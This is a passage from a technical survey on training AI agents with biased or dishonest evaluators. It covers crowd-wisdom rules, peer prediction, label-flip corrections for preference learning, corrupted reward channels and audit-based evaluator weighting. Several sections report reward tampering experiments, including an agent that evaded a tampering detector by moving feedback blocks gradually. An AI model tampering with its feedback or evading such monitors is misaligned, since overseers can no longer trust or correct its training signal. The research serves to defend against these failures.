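Another approach is to ask evaluators to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and how many others they think will say yes, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65 percent say yes but people on average expect 75 percent to, the rule chooses no.

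One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. Their predictions therefore lower the average predicted share of yes votes only a little, so the actual share is below that average.

To see why the rule works, let a be the share of people who would say yes if yes were correct, and b the share who would say yes if no were correct. People whose evidence favours yes are more common when yes is correct, so a is larger than b. Someone who knows both shares but is unsure of the answer predicts a weighted average of them,

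predicted share = P(yes)·a + P(no)·b.

If no is correct, the actual share is b, which is below the prediction of anyone not certain of no. If yes is correct, the actual share is a, which is above the prediction of anyone not certain of yes. The comparison therefore gives the right answer even if a majority says yes in both cases.

Prelec and colleagues use two hypothetical models of such questions to show why votes and confidence are not enough to find the right answer. In both models, two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6.

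| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Would say yes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Probability of yes before anyone's own evidence | 58% | 33% |
| Actually say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The votes and the confidence are identical in the two columns, so no method that uses only them can get both questions right. Unlike Dawid-Skene, the rule also doesn't need a record of how the same people answered other questions.

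Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48 percent fewer errors, compared with 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. On most general knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

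The art prices show how the rule corrects a shared bias. Expensive works are rare, so most people guess low when they don't recognise one. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of saying correctly that it was worth more than $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote was right only 10 percent of the time. Because professionals expected few votes for the high price, the rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to choose that answer.

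### What happens when evaluators shade their answers

The proof assumes a large crowd with shared and accurate beliefs about a and b. It also assumes that people draw their evidence independently, given the correct answer, and report both their vote and their prediction honestly. Prelec and colleagues show that the rule tolerates some departures from these assumptions. For example, if some people find the prediction too hard and say 50 percent, the result only moves closer to the majority vote. But if everything people know points to the wrong answer, the rule will choose that answer.

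A bias that everyone expects does no harm. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes when yes is correct, and 60 percent would say yes when no is correct. If half of those who would have said no say yes out of politeness, the shares become 95 and 80 percent. People who know about the politeness predict a share between these two, so the actual 80 percent is still surprisingly low when no is correct.

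The rule fails if people don't expect the politeness. They would then predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes, say 75 on average. Since 80 percent actually say yes, yes would be the surprisingly popular answer. Sycophantic evaluators who don't realise how common sycophancy is could produce this error.

Dishonest predictions can also change the result. In the case where 65 percent say yes and the average prediction is 75 percent, suppose a fifth of the people predict 0 percent because they want yes to win. The average prediction falls to 60 percent, and yes wins without anyone changing their vote. Prelec and colleagues warn of this kind of manipulation. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule was designed for people who do not act strategically, and proposes its own voting mechanism.

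### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction is designed to reward honesty by scoring each report against other people's reports, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One such scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, scores people's predictions of how others will answer for accuracy. It scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. If 65 percent of people say yes and the predicted share was 75 percent, a yes scores log(0.65/0.75) = −0.14 and a no scores log(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. Prelec and colleagues suggest the scheme as a protection against manipulation, because honest answers maximise the expected score when others also answer honestly.

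Besides honest reporting, peer prediction schemes can have stable outcomes in which the reports contain no information. In the simplest scheme, two evaluators are each paid 1 if they agree. If both are honest and right 80 percent of the time, they agree on 68 percent of questions. If both always say "good", they agree on every question, and neither gains by switching to honesty while the other doesn't.

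A designer can remove this reward by subtracting how often the two agree when they answer different questions. Always saying "good" then earns 1 − 1 = 0, while honesty earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 if half the answers are good. But if both say "good" to the longer half of the answers, they agree on every question and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Evaluators who all follow an easy-to-see feature, such as length or flattery, can therefore earn more than honest ones.

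*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models by scoring a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict other models' answers. The resulting ranking can also serve as a training signal. But incentives for honesty can correct only deliberate misreporting. An evaluator who sincerely believes the flattering answer is better will honestly say so, and if other evaluators share that belief, their reports will support it.

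### Questions that change as the agent learns

Truth discovery does not assume that each report is true, but it usually still assumes that the questions are fixed in advance and that the sources do not react to what the method learns. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the standard methods as offline, working on a finished batch of data, whereas an evaluator's reliability may drift while an agent trains.

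Some methods update as reports arrive. *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) presents CrowdSense, an algorithm that chooses which people to ask about each new item and weights their votes. But it is designed to estimate the crowd's majority opinion at lower cost, so if the majority is biased, its target is the biased answer. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* also describes methods that detect copying between sources whose information changes over time, but these changes are not responses to a learner that benefits from them.

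In reinforcement learning, evaluators judge the agent's own outputs, and training changes those outputs. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators judged 57 percent of the answers correctly before training and 42 percent afterwards. Under the Dawid-Skene method, an evaluator with these accuracies should have a weight of 0.28 before training and −0.32 afterwards, so weights estimated before training would have the wrong sign after it. A developer could estimate the weights again from recent answers. But with most evaluators now worse than chance, starting from the majority vote or using a prior that favours accurate evaluators would probably swap the labels, so that correct answers were marked wrong and wrong answers correct.

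The surprisingly popular rule has a similar weakness. In the same experiment, approval of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 percent. Suppose evaluators still expect 41 percent of people to approve a wrong answer and 80 percent to approve a right one, and therefore predict about 60 percent approval when they are unsure whether an answer is right. A wrong answer from the trained model then gets 65 percent approval, which is more than they predicted, so the rule accepts it as correct.

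## Can preference learning separate what people want from how they err?

Preference learning looks for the reward that best explains people's choices. Those choices reflect both what people want and the mistakes they make, so any method must assume something about the mistakes before it can infer what people want. Random mistakes are fairly easy to allow for, but consistent ones are much harder because they can produce the same choices as a real preference.

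### One reward and occasional slips

Standard preference learning assumes that all raters share one reward and that they err less often as the difference in reward grows. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose the worse answer 27 percent of the time if it scores one point less, 12 percent if it scores two points less and 2 percent if it scores four points less. The proofs in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* make stricter assumptions, with one fixed human reward function and noise-free ratings.

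Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula are useful because their frequency shows how much better one answer is than another. A rater who never erred would always choose the better answer, whether it was slightly or vastly better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning what to do. If an observer knows only that a person's regret grows more slowly than time, the person's behaviour shows their favourite action in each state but nothing general about how they value the others. If the person's errors follow the Boltzmann rule, which extends Bradley-Terry to any number of options, the observer can also estimate the rewards with a known margin of error.

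The formula misleads when raters' errors are systematic rather than random. If most raters overlook a subtle mistake and choose the wrong answer 70 percent of the time, the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher than the correct one.

### Repairing random flips

Suppose that raters truly prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time, but each label has a 20 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, whichever answer won. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the recorded comparisons. Someone who knows the flip rate can recover the true figure:

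(0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8.

This is Wang and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards, with both error rates at 0.2.

The correction matters even though A still wins most comparisons without it, because flips shrink large differences more than small ones. An 80 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points and a 99 percent preference to 4.60, but the flips reduce the measured gaps to 0.75 and 1.35. Suppose a change to the model makes three answers worse by the smaller gap and one answer better by the larger gap. The true total rises by 0.4 points, but the measured total falls by 0.9, so training would reject an improvement.

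Many developers now use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the matching correction for DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With a flip rate of ε, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

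At ε = 0.2, this gives the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and its reverse a weight of −0.33. Because 80% of the recorded labels are right, the average weight is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 for the right label and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 for the wrong one.

The correction fails if the errors always favour one kind of answer. Suppose raters would, on reflection, choose an agreeable answer over a candid one 40 percent of the time, but politeness changes 30 percent of their candid choices into agreeable ones. The agreeable answer then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58 percent of comparisons, and politeness has flipped 18 percent of all labels. A developer who knows this rate but assumes that flips are random would estimate the true preference as (0.58 − 0.18) / 0.64, or 62.5 percent, which is further from 40 percent than the uncorrected figure.

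Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer over the candid one in 58 percent of comparisons. If we knew that raters err only when they prefer the candid answer, and that they then choose the agreeable one 30 percent of the time, we could calculate how often they actually prefer the agreeable answer: (0.58 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.4, or 40 percent. But we cannot learn this error pattern from the comparisons alone, because raters who actually prefer the agreeable answer 58 percent of the time and never err would produce the same data.

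### Looking for individual errors

Newer methods let the chance of an error differ between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single flip rate with one that depends on the comparison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Its method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that affect training most. The paper proves limits on how far an attacker who flips at most K labels can move the resulting policy.

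Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own reliability weight w. If the model thinks that the recorded choice matches the true preference with probability p, the method takes the chance of seeing that label to be

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p).

The method estimates a weight for each label together with the policy. It uses a label as given when the weight is 1, ignores it when the weight is one half, and reverses it when the weight is 0. A penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly conflicts with the label.

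| Method | Error it allows | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate correction | Every label is equally likely to flip | The flip rate |
| Comparison-dependent flip rate | Some comparisons flip more often than others | A correct model of what causes flips |
| Reliability weights | Any comparison may be unreliable | A first model that already points in roughly the right direction |
| Trim-K | An attacker chooses the flips | A limit on how many there are |

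Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose a learner already knows that honest raters prefer A 80 percent of the time, and a flip is as likely as not. From one label, its best guess about whether a flip occurred is still wrong 20 percent of the time, because honest raters sometimes pick B. To find every flip among 20,000 comparisons, the learner would need score gaps of about 10 points, which few real comparisons have. At that gap, an honest rater picks the worse answer roughly once in 20,000 comparisons.

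Training can still improve when some flipped labels go undetected. Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing up to 30 percent of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by standard DPO on the original labels. With 30 percent of labels reversed, standard DPO won 35 percent of these comparisons, a fixed-rate correction won 40 percent and the reliability weights won 55 percent. Another method that corrects individual comparisons did about as well. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a separate test on safety data in which fixed-rate corrections also did worse as the flip rate rose.

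The reliability weights flagged only about 30 percent of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others. They also won 53 percent of contests when the researchers had reversed no labels, so correcting reversed labels cannot explain the whole advantage.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. In simulations with known rewards, the reliability weights removed about half of the extra estimation error that random flips caused in standard DPO, but only about a quarter when the flips depended on a feature of the answers.

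The weights depend on the model's own estimate of what raters prefer, so the method shares two weaknesses with truth discovery. If most raters share a bias, the accurate raters look unreliable. The equations also work equally well with every label and every weight reversed, so the method has to start by treating the labels as correct.

### Raters who want different things

Raters can disagree without erring, since they may have different tastes or the developer may have given them different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context when they affect the feedback but are missing from the data. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines the raters' views by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives.

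For example, suppose that 55 percent of raters rank a frank answer first, a cautious one second and a vague one last. The other 45 percent rank the cautious answer first, the vague one second and the frank one last. If all pairs appear equally often, the cautious answer wins 45 percent of its comparisons with the frank answer and all of its comparisons with the vague one, for an average of 72.5 percent. The frank answer wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two. The reward model therefore ranks the cautious answer first, although most raters prefer the frank one.

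A compromise may be a reasonable result, but whether it wins depends on which answers are in the data. Without the vague answer, the frank one would come first. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone in the majority falsely ranks the vague answer above the cautious one, the cautious answer's average falls to 45 percent and the frank answer wins with 55 percent.

The proposed remedy is to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In experiments with chatbots, this revealed hidden context in the data and made the chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around their safety training. Developers can tell from a wide distribution that raters disagree, but not whether the raters differ in taste or some of them are mistaken.

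### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot separate what people want from how they err using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

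Consider a rater who always picks the more flattering of two answers. Each of these explanations predicts the same choices:

- The rater wants flattery and chooses well.
- The rater wants accuracy but mistakes flattery for it.
- The rater wants nothing and picks flattering answers out of habit.
- The rater hates flattery and always chooses what they want least.

In general, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for each reward function some planner would produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Without further assumptions, the observer cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

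Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably separate what they want from how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, "the person wants to do whatever they do" is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length. If the data fit someone who loves accuracy and usually chooses well, they also fit someone who hates accuracy and usually chooses badly, and the two explanations are almost the same length.

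They also argue that a realistic explanation is longer than these absurd ones because it must specify the person's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to state how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has a smaller effect on what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture based on the variety of human biases and on people's disagreements about what is rational. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the results require a language in which the basic operations are short.

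### Replies that add assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and see their result as a reason to find a small set of good ones. Researchers who have replied to this result differ mainly in what they assume.

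If the learner knows how someone errs, the error may even help it infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner finds out nothing about the rewards from their choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner their preference.

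In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one version that starts from a planner that makes random mistakes, then adjusts it to fit a consistently irrational agent. They call it a promising first attempt, but its starting point already assumes that people are nearly rational, which rules out people who try to get what they hate.

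Sometimes the reward is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study of serves in professional tennis. If winning the game is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, players' choices of serve can reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. The study also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Economists often do the reverse and assume that people's beliefs are accurate to infer what they want.

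These assumptions are often reasonable, but data of the same kind cannot confirm them. If a developer wrongly assumes that raters make only random errors, a consistent error will become part of the inferred reward, which will still fit the data well.

### A biased user in an unbiased world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which the user learns from experience. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of success. An AI system sees the choices but not the outcomes, and tries to tell whether the user perceives those outcomes accurately.

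The user chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. On each round, it draws a plausible success rate for every option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, so it tries promising options more often but still tries doubtful ones sometimes. A biased user follows the same procedure and updates its beliefs correctly, but misperceives some outcomes.

In the simplest case, the distortion is fixed. The user sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

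u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

Suppose a student can study by rereading notes, which works 20 percent of the time, or by taking practice tests, which works 70 percent of the time. The student recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. Rereading then appears to work 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 percent of the time, and practice tests 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 85 percent.

Biechy and colleagues prove that this student behaves exactly like an unbiased student for whom the methods really work 60 and 85 percent of the time. If both students start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of choosing each method. Whichever method they choose, they also have the same probability of perceiving a success, so their beliefs change in the same way, and this holds in every later round. No test that uses only their choices can tell the two students apart better than a coin toss, however many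 choices it uses.

In this example, the bias halves the difference between the two methods, from 50 to 25 percentage points, so the student learns more slowly but still comes to favour practice tests. Other distortions can make the worse method look better.

| What the student perceives | Apparent rate, rereading | Apparent rate, practice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome correctly | 20% | 70% |
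| Half of all failures as successes | 60% | 85% |
| 80% of failures as successes, for rereading only | 84% | 70% |
| 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes, for both | 70% | 45% |

The third row probably shows the more realistic danger, because rereading can make material feel familiar even when the student hasn't learned it. Biechy and colleagues state their theorem for a distortion that is the same for all options, but their proof also works when the distortion differs between options. With a shared distortion, the order reverses only if the user is more likely to see success after a failure than after a success, as in the last row.

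The result also holds only if the system lacks the true success rates. A system given rereading's success rate of 20 percent could detect that the student chooses it too often.

In simulations of six settings, classifiers that saw 500 rounds of choices identified the biased users with 49.5 to 50.3 percent accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8 and 50.7 percent in one of these settings. These simulations check the theorem's calculations but provide little evidence about people, since the simulated users followed its assumptions.

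### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias differs from a fixed distortion because it grows with the user's confidence. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the user always recognises a success, but the chance of noticing a failure is at most

C·(1 − m)^p,

where m is the success rate the user expects, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects success half the time notices at most a quarter of the failures. A user who expects it 90 percent of the time notices at most 1 percent.

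This can trap the user on a worse option. Each apparent success raises the user's expectation, which makes the next failure harder to notice. If the user perceives only successes, the chance of noticing a failure on round n falls roughly as 1/n^p. Because p is greater than 1, these chances have a finite sum, so the user has a positive probability of never noticing a failure. The chance of trying another option also falls quickly if the user initially considers near-perfect alternatives unlikely enough. A trapped user loses the same amount on average every round, so expected regret grows linearly with time, whereas without the bias it would grow only logarithmically.

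In one simulation, users chose among four options, the best of which succeeded 80 percent of the time. Biased users started out expecting a 67 percent success rate from an option that actually succeeded half the time, and 25 percent from each of the others. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on that option, and after 1,000 rounds biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones. Because these results depend on the chosen starting expectations, they don't estimate how often people get stuck.

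### Testing a user with failures

The AI system can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user still chooses it. Suppose a user's beliefs about the option amount to five past successes and one failure, so the user expects it to succeed 83 percent of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user would count five successes and 17 failures and expect a 23 percent success rate, below the 33 and 38 percent expected from two alternatives. A biased user who perceived all 16 failures as successes would expect 95 percent and keep choosing the option.

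Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two types of user as reliably as desired, if the biased user starts out confident enough. In their simulation with these starting beliefs, the system told the types apart with 95 percent accuracy after about 16 rounds when it forced the user to keep choosing the failing option. When it let users choose freely and made the option fail whenever they picked it, this took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered about ten of these failures instead of 16 because they soon switched.

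The bias in this simulation was extreme, with the user initially noticing only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked when users initially noticed about 8 percent of failures. At about 11 percent, the version with free choice did not reach the target within 600 rounds, but the version that forced choices still reached it in about 24 rounds.

Qwen3-4B used the results of such tests less well. Its yes-or-no verdicts were 68 percent accurate when the system forced choices and 55 percent accurate when it didn't. Its confidence scores were more informative. At best, a biased user had a 92 percent chance of getting a higher score than an unbiased one, so the scores contained useful evidence, but the threshold for turning them into verdicts was badly set.

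In another test, Qwen3-4B played the user. When an invented history suggested that success was likely, it reported failures as successes up to 35 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues say this closely matches their model of confirmation bias, but their fitted formula predicts at most about 14 percent over the range they tested, so the match is loose.

### What remains unknown, and the cost to users

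Passive observation might still reveal confirmation bias, since the impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions and Biechy and colleagues leave the question open for confirmation bias. Forced failures may not reveal a fixed distortion. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures reacts to forced failures in the same way as an unbiased user. Forced failures do provide evidence if the user, like the student, sometimes mistakes failures for successes, but no one has worked out how many the system would need.

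Real users would probably not tolerate the test. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row could frustrate people, destroy their trust or make them leave. The test could also label people biased when they keep choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they correctly believe that the failures are temporary. Biechy and colleagues say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that any such test needs consent, low stakes and real evidence against the user's belief. They did not test people, and detecting a bias would not by itself correct it.

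### When the rater's condition changes

A rater's errors may also depend on how the rater feels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could change what raters reward. Someone who has spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm might start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. A reward model would then learn an average over the raters' states instead of one stable preference.

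Suppose that rested raters are evenly split between two answers, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. If raters make a fifth of the judgements under strain, the comforting answer wins 53 percent of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 0.12 that later training can magnify. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the advantage, and testing the reward model on further judgements from the same workforce would not reveal it, because those judgements would contain the same shift.

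Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no results from real data. Most of the evidence they cite for strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing material raters see, the more they will favour validating answers, but testing this requires companies' private records.

The planned pilot study would instead test three versions of one open model, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. This could show whether the study's measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether strain on the raters caused any difference between the versions. A controlled experiment could come closer to showing that by having the same people judge the same answers when rested and when under strain. If their choices changed, developers would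 still have to decide which choices to train on.

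## What outside information lets an agent judge its evaluators?

An agent that has only its evaluators' ratings cannot tell whether the evaluators are mostly right. It needs outside information, such as a question with a known answer, a rating given under different conditions, or a program that checks the work. How much this information helps depends on what it covers and whether it shares the ratings' bias.

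### Why the agent has to assume something

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The paper describes such errors with a corruption function, which turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes there.

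Their no-free-lunch theorem covers an agent that can rule nothing out. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let every true reward function and every corruption function be possible. Then for any policy π, any starting state and any number of steps t,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

Regret here means latent regret, and the worst case is the environment where it is greatest.

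The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image. Each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. Its true rewards in the two environments therefore add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in the original environment, and let G be the total for π. The regret of π is M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest M − m proves the theorem.

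Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps showering or baking, and one of these is worth 1 per step and the other 0. If it always showers, it loses either nothing or 100. If it tosses a coin at each step, it loses 50 on average in both cases, which is the smallest worst-case loss the theorem allows. The theorem compares only worst cases, so an agent could still do better than random on average if one environment is far more likely than its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that no agent can outperform a random one.

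Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. If 100 states are at risk of corruption, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.99 per step in the long run. An agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward can lose just as much, because it eventually settles in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

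An agent without outside information can limit the damage by optimising less. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested such agents on a grid of 25 squares, including one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. When four other squares were worth 0.9, quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. With only one good square, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.38, since it was about as likely to choose the corrupt square as the good one. The method therefore requires good options to outnumber overrated ones, which is unlikely if evaluators overrate every flattering answer.

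### Feedback about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

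Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, and at most one of these rooms distorts the rewards it observes while there. If the robot can observe each room's reward only from inside that room, and it observes 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the true values could be 1 and 0, both 0, or both 1. If it can instead observe both rooms' rewards from either room, and both times it gets 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, those values must be correct, because at least one of the rooms doesn't distort rewards.

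An agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe it from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. If q is 2, five states are enough, because at least three give the correct value. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an agent that can reach every state learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step can fall to zero.

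This result assumes that feedback is distorted only when the agent is in certain places, and is exactly right everywhere else. That is reasonable for faulty sensors, but an evaluator who overrates flattery does so in every room, so asking again from other rooms would produce the same error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably require different assumptions.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, and learns only from that evaluation.

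Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and pressing a certain button 0, but pressing the button adds 100 to the next rating. An agent that does each half the time, and is rated on what it has just done, sees 1 for working and 100 for pressing. With decoupled approval, half of the questions about each action follow a button press, so working averages 51 and pressing averages 50. The button raises both averages by 50, so its effect cancels out, as a trainer's changing standard did in COACH. This works only if tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

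Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
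| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on immediate approval, which removed the incentive to set up future opportunities for tampering. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18 to 6 percent. The tampering detector ended 98 percent of episodes for an agent that was not trained against it, but an agent trained with the penalty learned to get past it by moving the blocks a little at a time.

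These figures come from only two training runs per agent. The supervisor was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so its judgements were accurate by design. The experiment shows that decoupling can protect good feedback from tampering, but decoupling cannot correct a supervisor who misjudges an action.

### Epistemic Source Alignment

Ghasemi and Crowley address misjudgement with a six-step method called Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA). It compares evaluators with an audit signal and gives less weight to those who disagree with it. The audits, which Ghasemi and Crowley call axioms, are occasional checks against verifiable truths such as safety rules, physical constants or logical facts.

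1. Give each of the M evaluators a weight of 1/M.
2. Take an action and collect a rating y_m from every evaluator m.
3. With a fixed probability, 10 percent in the tests, look up an audit value z for the action.
4. After an audit, multiply each evaluator's weight by exp(−η·|y_m − z|), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Average the ratings using these weights.
6. Give the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward.

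The constant η sets how strongly each error counts. Take the ten evaluators from the earlier example, where action A is worth 1, action B is worth 0, and eight evaluators overrate B by 2. If the agent picks each action half the time, these eight are off by 1 on average. The other two are always right, and so are the audits. The eight start with four times the combined weight of the two, and after n audits at η = 0.5 this ratio is about

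4 × exp(−0.5n).

After three audits it is 0.89, which lowers B's weighted score to 0.94, just below A's. After 12 audits, or about 120 steps, it is below 0.01. The weights change only at audits, so progress depends on the number of audits.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove this exponential decline under a condition they call informational dominance, which requires every biased evaluator to have a larger average audit error than every honest one, by at least some fixed margin. Under this condition, the number of biased evaluators has little effect on how many audits are needed. In this example, a hundred times as many biased evaluators would require only about nine more audits. The main question is therefore whether the audits separate the two groups, which the proof assumes.

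### The three tests

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulations, each with 80 percent biased evaluators in the main comparison.

| Test | True reward | What biased evaluators report | Length and number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10 × 10 grid | +20 at the goal, −50 in lava, −0.1 per step | +10 for a worthless "candy" square, −1 for lava | 5,000 episodes, 10 runs |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Forward speed, less a small cost for effort, plus a bonus for staying up | A penalty equal to the robot's speed | 50,000 steps, 5 runs |
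| A bandit with 10 actions | The value of the action | Ratings with a systematic bias | 5,000 steps, 20 runs |

On the grid, agents that used the average or median rating went for the candy, while ESA recovered a policy that respected the safety rule. In the Hopper test, the robot learned to stand still with averaging, but with ESA it learned to hop at a speed above 2, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

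In the bandit test, ESA's latent regret grew more slowly than time, while averaging and Dawid-Skene had the steady losses that Proposition 1 predicts. ESA's average reward was about 2.13, compared with 0.94 for a simplified imitation method that copied the majority. In two variations, the bias changed over time. When biased evaluators could adjust their bias to regain influence, they reduced their bias almost to zero. When bias spread between evaluators through a social network, ESA shifted its weight to the evaluators who were still honest.

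Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the share of biased evaluators in the bandit test. With no biased evaluators, ESA did slightly worse than the consensus methods. Dawid-Skene did very well at 20 percent, had begun to lose more reward at 40 percent, and failed at 60 percent. ESA still worked at 60 and 80 percent. Every method failed at 100 percent.

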